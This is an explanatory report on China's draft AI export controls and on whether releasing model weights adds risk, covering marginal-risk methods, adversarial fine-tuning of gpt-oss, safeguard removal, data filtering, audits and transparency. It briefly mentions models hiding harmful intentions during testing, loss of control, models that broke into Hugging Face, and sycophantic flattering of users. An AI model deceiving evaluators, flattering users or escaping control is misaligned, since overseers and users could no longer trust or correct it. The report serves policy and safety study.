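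**Licensed weights.** The company needs a licence to send the weights so that the customer can run the model itself. This applies even if the company keeps the intellectual property, because Chinese law treats permission to use a technology as a form of export. A separate exclusion covers light versions that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. JT&N advises companies not to rely on the label "on-device", since the ministry hasn't said how small or simplified a model must be to qualify.

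**Foreign servers.** A company may want to run its model on servers in São Paulo to give local users faster answers. The ministry counts this as an export because the weights leave China, even if no outsider sees them. It considers the risk fairly low if the company uses its own cloud, and may then grant a licence automatically. The company would have a weaker case for an automatic licence if it used a Brazilian firm's servers.

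**Open release.** If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, including the Brazilian customer. The ministry would grant a licence automatically, and says that in most such cases companies could export as soon as they had reported. Once published, the weights are no longer subject to the controls. This exclusion covers only what the company has published, so if it keeps the training code secret and later sells it to the customer, it needs a licence for the code.

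Oddly, the company would need ordinary approval to sell the weights to one bank, but only automatic approval to give them to everyone. The rescinded American rule on model weights had a similar gap. The Chinese version makes more sense if the ministry wants to promote free release while keeping track of private sales than if it wants to keep technology from a rival, who could download the model.

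American developers need no permission to publish weights, whereas the Chinese draft treats the release of a restricted model as an export that requires a government license, even if the government always grants one. However, the Chinese draft is more permissive about online use than the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic.

The ministry also offers automatic licences or similar help to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or help to write international standards. It promises further help for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

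### What already applies

The licence requirements and bans in the draft were apparently not yet in force in early December 2026. The public could comment on them until 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's note posted on 1 December, says the government will fix the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still described a proposal. Law firms sometimes post notes weeks after writing them, so these dates are not conclusive.

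Registration, by contrast, has been compulsory since 16 October and will remain so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must enter the transaction in the Commerce Ministry's online system, name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Companies must also register exports that were under way but unfinished on 16 October, such as a licence under which they still owe a foreign customer new versions.

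JT&N explains that registration is meant to inform the government about exports and potential risks. It is not a request for permission, but companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. This is hard because one criterion refers to a top ten without specifying it.

It is also unclear whether companies must register an open release. The listed situations resemble business deals, and uploading a file to Hugging Face involves no particular customer. But the uploaded licence gives people abroad permission to use Chinese technology, which is one of the listed situations. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, and suspects that the ministry had in mind open-sourcing and the sharing of code within a corporate group. A company releasing a model with two trillion parameters during this period would be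 prudent to register it.

ChinaTalk found no precedent for requiring registration while a revision of the catalogue was still a draft. It suggests that the government wants better data before it decides what to license. It also connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. Under the draft, companies would need an export licence for similar sales.

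### How companies have responded

Companies knew before October that the government was considering limits. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether open or closed. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University suggested watching for two signs of a change: developers no longer publishing their best models, and open models with limits required by the government.

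Alibaba's behaviour resembles the first sign, but the company was already moving in that direction for commercial reasons before the draft existed. It published the weights of most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. In January 2026 Chinese media reported that its engineers wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about income from the API. In April Alibaba again kept its top model closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were publishing theirs. Webster concluded that this was company strategy, not government pressure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship without weights in November. The draft may have influenced that decision.

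The second, stronger sign is that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft gives companies a reason to do this, because it would ban the export of AI tools that write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic licences are available only for technologies in the restricted group, so a company whose unpublished model fell under this ban could not use the open-source route. Removing the ability would avoid the problem. It is uncertain whether the ban would cover a general model that happens to be good at hacking, but a cautious company would not want to take the risk.

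Concern about misuse is another reason for caution. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm in cybersecurity and biology. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Caution about cyberattacks therefore began before the proposed ban, though the ban probably strengthened it.

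The draft could also encourage some open releases in the short term. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish very large models before the catalogue becomes final, because the controls do not cover models that are already public.

### A retreat from openness, tiered control or routine regulation?

The ministry's draft gives open releases easier treatment than private sales, which is the main evidence that China is not retreating from openness. A government that wanted to stop companies from publishing strong models would be unlikely to offer them automatic licences to do so. Some observers nevertheless suspect a retreat, and the July meetings, Alibaba's closed flagship and the licensing of the largest models support their view. Even if it allows open releases, the government may be reducing what open models can do, as the cyber ban suggests.

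Official media describe the revision as routine. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and so must update the catalogue to protect national security. They say that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. The Commerce Ministry also calls the revision normal work not aimed at any country. The legal procedure is routine, but AI models are a new addition, and ChinaTalk observes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, called the draft "more than routine maintenance".

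Cheung and Wang's prediction of tiered control, published two months before the draft, has held up best. They expected the government to let companies release basic models freely, but to review frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones in China. They took the idea partly from Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University. Under his proposal, companies would only have to file information about ordinary open-source technology, but frontier technology would face security assessments and export controls, and technology that bears on national security would in principle not be open-sourced. The draft has a similar structure. Most AI technology would remain free to export, the strongest models would need licences and a few technologies could not be exported at all.

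It is considerably more lenient than Chen's proposal in the middle tier, because a company that wants to publish a frontier model would get an automatic licence instead of undergoing a security assessment. Officials could tighten this without a new law by keeping the licence requirement but no longer granting licences automatically. Akin notes that the government has not yet published all the details of the easier procedures. Until it does, developers can't tell whether they will only have to notify officials or whether officials will be able to object before a release.

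## Does releasing weights make AI more dangerous?

Once a model's weights are public, a criminal can run it at home, where the developer can neither see nor stop anything. This alone doesn't show that the release made the world more dangerous, because the same criminal already has search engines, hacking tools, hosted chatbots and earlier open-weight models. Researchers therefore argue mostly about marginal risk, which can be written as a difference:

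marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about the second term.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure based on threat modelling in computer security. The team came mainly from universities but included people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. They count a model as open if its weights are widely available, so Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 all qualify.

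Software that finds security flaws automatically helps attackers break into systems and helps defenders find and repair the same flaws.

| Step | Question | Answer for automated flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: attackers need one flaw, defenders must cover them all, and free tools have long helped attackers |
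| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of protection, scanning one's own software, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add to existing tools and closed models? | No known case of attackers succeeding this way, and closed providers also struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt to the new risk? | Yes: they can use language models too, for instance to explain malicious code |
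| 6. Assumptions | What must hold for the answer to be right? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't tip the balance towards attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Forgers have long made such images with Photoshop, but once someone adapts an open image model to depict a particular person, anyone can use the adapted version without skill. Providers of closed image generators can block requests for such images. There were already victims. Some of the models run on a phone, so nobody could withdraw those models. The team recommended acting against the adapted models and the spread of the images.

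"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show that open release adds to it. A lack of evidence also doesn't show that the risk is low, especially for rare and severe harms.

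The method doesn't determine whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, leaves out the downsides of withholding a useful model, and covers only dangers that people have already identified.

### What the developer loses and outsiders gain

A developer that publishes weights can no longer recall the model or see how people use it, so it can't spot a pattern of abuse or trace an attack to an account. Kapoor and colleagues point out that services dedicated to hosting models know which ones their customers use. Developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with these services, but it wouldn't cover copies on private machines.

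Users of released weights also don't have to install a repaired version. A flaw in a popular model spreads to the many products built on it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Developers also lose control over labelling the model's output. A hosted service can attach a hidden mark to every image it generates, but someone running the model locally can leave it out, which makes fakes harder to trace.

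Releasing weights lets outsiders do things that the developer might have refused, neglected or done badly. Auditors can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use, and scientists can study its internal calculations. Some research needs a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated how people behave online, including abusive posts that most closed models would have suppressed. Running a model locally also keeps confidential records private and helps defenders when a closed provider's filters block their requests, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

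Releasing weights also lets users decide for themselves what a model should refuse, whereas the developer of a closed model decides for all its users. This is useful to a novelist who writes about crime but dangerous when the user is a criminal.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated harm by reporting how often the model refuses dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this measure is flawed because a determined attacker will change the model first. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company released it.

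"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", a 2025 OpenAI paper, considers an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. OpenAI's researchers trained one version of the model to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

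The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though its lead was often too small to be sure of. In further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. The altered model scored above human experts on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. But it scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which is closer to what someone attempting the work would need.

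The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. No version of it outperformed o3, and no model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints from the researchers. Most failures had general causes, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live system.

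These results are much better evidence than a refusal rate, and they support OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk at the time. The company was judging its own model, although SecureBio ran some of the tests and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the findings. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the Chinese models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get elsewhere. But their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. Most of the tests also measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills.

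### How far open-weight models trail

The second term in the formula changes whenever someone releases a stronger model. The lag between the best closed and the best open-weight models shows how long defenders have to prepare, the period that the US agency NTIA called the policymaking runway.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, which ranged from work for technically minded beginners to problems for people with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated attack on a company network. The main simulation had 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish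 it. Each model tried it ten times.

The researchers tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed model that had performed about as well.

| Test | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks (July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks (July 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack (July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
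| AISI, simulated network attack (July 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of hacking tests (October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of general ability (May 2026) | The best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |

AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not itself the best at hacking.

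AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened again. For general ability, Epoch AI first estimated a lag of three months and later four, so the lag depends on the ability being measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, led all models on a coding leaderboard, but in a joint hacking test by AISI and CAISI, reported by The Decoder, it led only the open-weight models.

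The models also differ in price. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may prefer a weaker model that costs about a seventieth as much.

The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, so the results overstate what these models could do to a well-defended company. The results may also slightly understate the models' abilities, because AISI didn't try especially hard to get the most out of the open-weight models. AISI doesn't expect the lag to be a reliable guide to the future. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before that jump. If Epoch AI measured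 its lag from the release of GLM-5.3 in August, that model had not caught up with the April jump either.

### Why the marginal risk keeps changing

The 2024 analysis of automated flaw-finding by Kapoor and colleagues gives a different result with 2026 evidence. They knew of no attackers who had succeeded with open models. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported attacks that used a DeepSeek model. The report shows that attackers find open-weight models useful, which nobody could show in 2024. It doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model, because the hackers might have switched to another tool.

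Attackers use other companies' AI services too. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (August 2026) describes attacks that abused businesses' own language models, including one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them, but it also sees more of them than most researchers do.

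Closed models have become harder to misuse, which raises the marginal risk of open ones. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, its closed model o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks and was better at hacking than gpt-oss. An attacker with an ordinary account could therefore get stronger help from OpenAI's closed model than from its open one. By mid-2026, Anthropic reserved such help for customers it had approved. Attackers who can't get past such controls are left with weaker alternatives, so an open-weight model of a given ability now adds more risk. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 hardly ever refused AISI's hacking tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

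Closed models can also be tricked, so releasing weights adds less danger than it otherwise would. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues advise testing how well a closed provider's safeguards work instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

Each open release lowers the marginal risk of the next one by raising the level of what everyone already has. A long series of releases can therefore become dangerous even though each one looked acceptable. Suppose that developers publish any model that is at most 5% more capable than the best open model available. After 14 releases at that limit, the best open model would be almost twice as capable as at the start (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98), although every developer had followed the rule.

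Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and advise developers to consider the total danger a model poses (absolute risk) as well as the danger it adds (marginal risk). They think even small open models may reach OpenAI's "High" threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer can honestly pass a marginal-risk test and still contribute to a level of danger that no single developer would have chosen.

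### Can safeguards survive a release?

Releasing weights would be safer if safeguards were durable, or tamper-resistant, meaning that they kept working after other people changed the weights. Most existing safeguards are not, because developers add them after the model has learned the dangerous material, and further training can bring that knowledge back. Tse and colleagues report that even methods for making a model forget something tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

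*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could be kept from learning about biological weapons in the first place. The team, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The stricter approach deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

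The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology closely related to dangerous biology. They first had to revise the test, because a program that always chose the longest answer scored 46%. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was unaffected.

The team then acted as attackers by training the models further on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after their original training. Earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics. This matters for companies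 that adapt open-weight models for their own use.

The resistance is considerable by the field's standards but small in absolute terms. The attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to begin such an attack could afford to continue it. They think suitable data is the bigger obstacle, and cite a cost of more than $200,000 to create the data collection and tests they used.

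A more basic weakness of the method is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with the question, for example through a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the model further. They note, though, that a person with such a search tool could find the information without the model. Their models were far smaller and weaker than the ones that governments worry about, and nobody yet knows whether the results apply to those.

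OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks less encouraging. The company roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two findings are compatible if a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, so that only near-complete removal makes a difference.

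Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking skills are probably hard to filter out, because much of the knowledge they require is ordinary programming. Tencent and Moonshot removed some cyber functions from releases in November 2026, but users may be able to partly restore them through further training.

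Developers can therefore make an open-weight model harder to misuse, but they can't yet promise that it will stay that way. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should report more uncertainty in their estimates of the remaining risk for open-weight models than for models behind an API.

### Stricter thresholds for open weights

Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, and Concordia AI wrote their framework for open-weight models close to the frontier. It supplements a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Many of the general framework's precautions, such as checking who the customers are, assume that the developer keeps control of the model. In the open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues redo the process without that assumption.

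They judge a release by four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where and under what supervision people use the model. Once weights are public this can be almost anywhere, including a hospital or a criminal's server.
- Threat source is who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.
- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible, especially any ability that is the main thing an attacker lacks.
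- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgement, not a separate test for each one.

One recommendation is to set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one is hosted and the other is downloadable. The hosted model's developer can refuse customers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this for the downloadable model, and a skilled team that removes its safeguards can share the result with unskilled people. The same ability can therefore be acceptable in the hosted model but not in the downloadable one. For the same reason, developers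 should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, instead of how the model behaves at release.

The judgement places a model in one of three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary documentation and some follow-up. They should release a yellow-zone model gradually or with restrictions, for example by giving access to approved researchers while they consider whether to publish the weights. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model. Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 4 would probably all be green today, since attackers can download stronger models.

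Z.AI describes GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. The company let approved security partners test the model first, then opened an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start until the weights came out, without permanently limiting the benefits to a few companies.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their analysis of open-weight risks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' wishes and they can't stop it. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This marginal-risk argument is correct about the present evidence. For instance, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, not weights that somebody had downloaded.

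But it is a poor reason for having no plan. If a hosted model began to behave dangerously, its developer could switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models for a different reason in June. Nobody could do that with thousands of private copies. Tse and colleagues also accept that further training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident and that advanced models can hide harmful intentions during testing. Both problems seem likely to make loss of control harder to handle after an open release. The general framework still has red lines for loss of control, so a developer who follows both documents wouldn't ignore the risk entirely.

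The fourth dimension is difficult to apply. Tse and colleagues say that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient "the receiving society" is, but downloadable weights reach many societies at once, so a release that Britain could absorb also reaches countries with much weaker cyber defences. A careful developer would have to judge by the least prepared country, which might rule out releasing most strong models, though a less careful developer could consider only its own country.

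The framework doesn't quantify how much lower the thresholds should be, and Z.AI would apply it to its own products. A commercial developer that publishes such rules has still done more than one that publishes none. But to judge whether a company followed its rules, outsiders need to know what thresholds it set before a release.

### Does restriction only move the risk?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that holding back a model doesn't remove the danger, because an attacker who can't download an American model can download a Chinese one or trick a closed one into helping. They also argue that restrictions deprive defenders of a tool and make everyone more dependent on a few companies.

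The claim about attackers depends on how the withheld model compares with what they can already get. Withholding a model weaker than the best open-weight one achieves almost nothing. For example, withholding gpt-oss today would not hinder anyone who can run GLM-5.3. But if the model would be the strongest available, attackers have no equal open-weight substitute, and withholding it delays them until another developer catches up. By AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates for hacking, that delay could be roughly half a year. The claim is therefore strong for most releases and weak for the few that would be the strongest available, which are the ones that worry governments.

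A half-year delay can be useful because defenders, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners, need time to fix the flaws they find and install the patches. It is much less useful if nobody uses the time, or if only a few hundred organisations have access to the better model.

The argument about closed models is also partly right. Kapoor and colleagues note that searching for software flaws isn't necessarily misuse, so even a provider that reads every request can't reliably tell which users mean harm. But a provider that discovers a failure can fix it and close the account, whereas a dangerous open release stays dangerous. If misuse moves from an open model to a closed one, the provider can therefore interrupt it.

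Decisions to release weights also pose a coordination problem. If every developer publishes because it expects others to publish a similar model anyway, their decisions make that expectation come true. Neither a single developer nor a government that restricts only its own companies can solve this. Fixed limits on absolute risk, applied to open models from every country, would address it, but no government can impose them alone.

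Restricting access to a model replaces some of the misuse risk with other harms. A company that keeps the only strong model can refuse customers or raise prices, and a government order can shut down its service. Kapoor and colleagues' method leaves out the harms of not releasing a model, so a developer who relies on it alone will underestimate the case for release. Models well behind the best open ones add almost no danger, so even modest benefits justify releasing them. For a model far ahead of the best open ones in hacking or biology, it is safer to delay release long enough for defenders to use it first, as Z.AI tried to arrange with GLM-5.3.

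## Who can be held to account for an open or a closed model?

Even a careful release can lead to harm. To hold someone to account for it, people must be able to see how the developer made the model and how it behaves, trace who used it for what, and find a person or organisation that has to answer for the result, for example in court. Knowing which model gave bad advice doesn't help a victim if nobody can say who was running it.

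Smith and colleagues point out that openness alone doesn't guarantee accountability. Each kind of release provides only part of what accountability requires.

| What people need | Open source release with its data (Olmo 3) | Open weights (gpt-oss, Llama 4) | Controlled access (GPT-5, Claude Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see how the developer made the model | Public data, code and training records | The developer's own description | The developer's own description, and whatever it shows to chosen auditors |
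| To see how the model behaves | Anyone can test it and examine its internal calculations | The same | Customers see answers; chosen testers may see more |
| To trace who used it for what | Only records kept by whoever runs a copy | The same | The developer's accounts and logs |
| Someone who must answer | The developer for the release, and whoever runs a copy for its use | The same | The developer for the model and the service, and its customers for their products |

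The public can examine an open-weight model, but not necessarily a product built on it. If a company fine-tunes gpt-oss, keeps its version private and offers it through an app, outsiders can study OpenAI's original model but not the company's version, which is as closed to them as GPT-5.

### Which audits need which access

An audit is a structured check of whether a system meets certain standards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out several levels of access and the methods each allows.

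| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own questions | Standard tests and attempts to trick the model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | More efficient searches for harmful answers |
| De facto white-box | The right to run any analysis on the developer's servers, without copying the weights | Studying internal calculations, fine-tuning, and calculating attacks instead of guessing them |
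| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Checking the data and tracing faults to the developer's decisions |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals different things to please them. With only black-box access, they can try many questions and compare the answers, but this doesn't show how the model would answer other questions. White-box access also lets them check whether the model's internal calculations represent the user's politics at all. Casper and colleagues argue that finding no such representation would be stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way.

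Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, so an auditor can have all the weights but none of the training data. Some problems are visible only in the data. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that earlier users had overlooked. Auditors also need the data to judge whether a developer used copyrighted works lawfully and to look for documents planted to corrupt the model.

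Few developers of open-weight models provide this material. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Developers also rarely share training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index. Someone who downloads gpt-oss therefore has complete white-box access but almost no outside-the-box access.

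Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a black-box audit is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum, because it produces concrete evidence of how a system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues accept that such tests are useful but warn that they can mislead, since a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Both are right, because a black-box audit can prove that a model fails in some cases but can't rule out other failures.

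The case for giving auditors deeper access is stronger for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of these models need full access to the weights and internal states because they have to modify the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A regulator that accepts a black-box audit report on a hosted model should therefore not accept one on a downloadable model.

Auditors can get deep access to a model without a public release. They could send their analyses to the developer to run, as Shevlane proposed for researchers. Casper and colleagues also suggest a secure room at the developer's offices, and contracts like those that bind financial auditors. On-site inspection is already routine in the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit sites. An auditor admitted to OpenAI on such terms could learn more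 about GPT-5 than the public can learn about gpt-oss. But developers have strong reasons to limit access unless the law requires it, and as far as Casper and colleagues knew in January 2024, outside auditors had received little more than black-box access.

### Do open developers disclose more?

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies tell the public about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025, and Exame was still reporting its results in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*).

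The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. Companies could then clarify or correct their entries, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

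The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of others. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 7 companies agreed to send reports, compared with 14 the year before.

Five of the 13 companies had published the weights of their main model. They averaged about 50 points, compared with about 35 for the eight closed developers. This lead depends heavily on IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The other four open developers averaged about 39. AI21 Labs scored 66, but the three most influential open developers did worse than several closed ones, with DeepSeek on 32, Meta on about 30 and Alibaba on 26. Writer, a closed developer that sells to businesses, scored 72. The type of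 customer may matter more than whether the weights are published, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which want assurances before they build a model into their own products.

Open developers used to be further ahead of closed developers in disclosing what went into their models. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they met 53% of the criteria for this kind of disclosure, while closed developers met 9%. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the median open developer was only 5.5 points ahead overall.

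The table gives the share of criteria that Meta and OpenAI each met, which the averages don't show. The researchers assessed Meta for Llama 4 and OpenAI for its closed model o3.

| Subject | Meta, for Llama 4 | OpenAI, for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| How the company obtained its training data | 33% | 8% |
| Size, content and availability of the data | 20% | 0% |
| Size, architecture and other facts about the model | 75% | 0% |
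| Risks and risk testing | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards added in training | 0% | 80% |
| Monitoring and incident reporting after release | 29% | 71% |

Meta disclosed more about Llama 4 itself than OpenAI did about o3, but OpenAI disclosed more about its model's risks and how it handles them. Publishing weights doesn't force a company to neglect those disclosures, since IBM also publishes weights and met every criterion on monitoring. A company can reward people who find flaws, or publish a procedure for reporting misuse, even if it can't see who uses its model.

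Wan and colleagues leave non-profit developers out of the index, so the comparison omits Olmo 3 and, with it, the most complete kind of open release. They also score whether a company has disclosed something, which doesn't show that the disclosure is true.

### Can a developer enforce its licence after the download?

A licence could in principle make users answerable to the developer. Meta's terms for Llama forbid military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence work. Özcan and colleagues treat the case as an allegation and cite it as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce.

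To stop a breach, Meta would first have to learn of it. In this case the researchers had published papers on their work, which a more secretive user would not do. Meta would then need to identify the user, establish a legal claim and find a court that the user obeys. An American judgment would have little effect on a military institute in Beijing.

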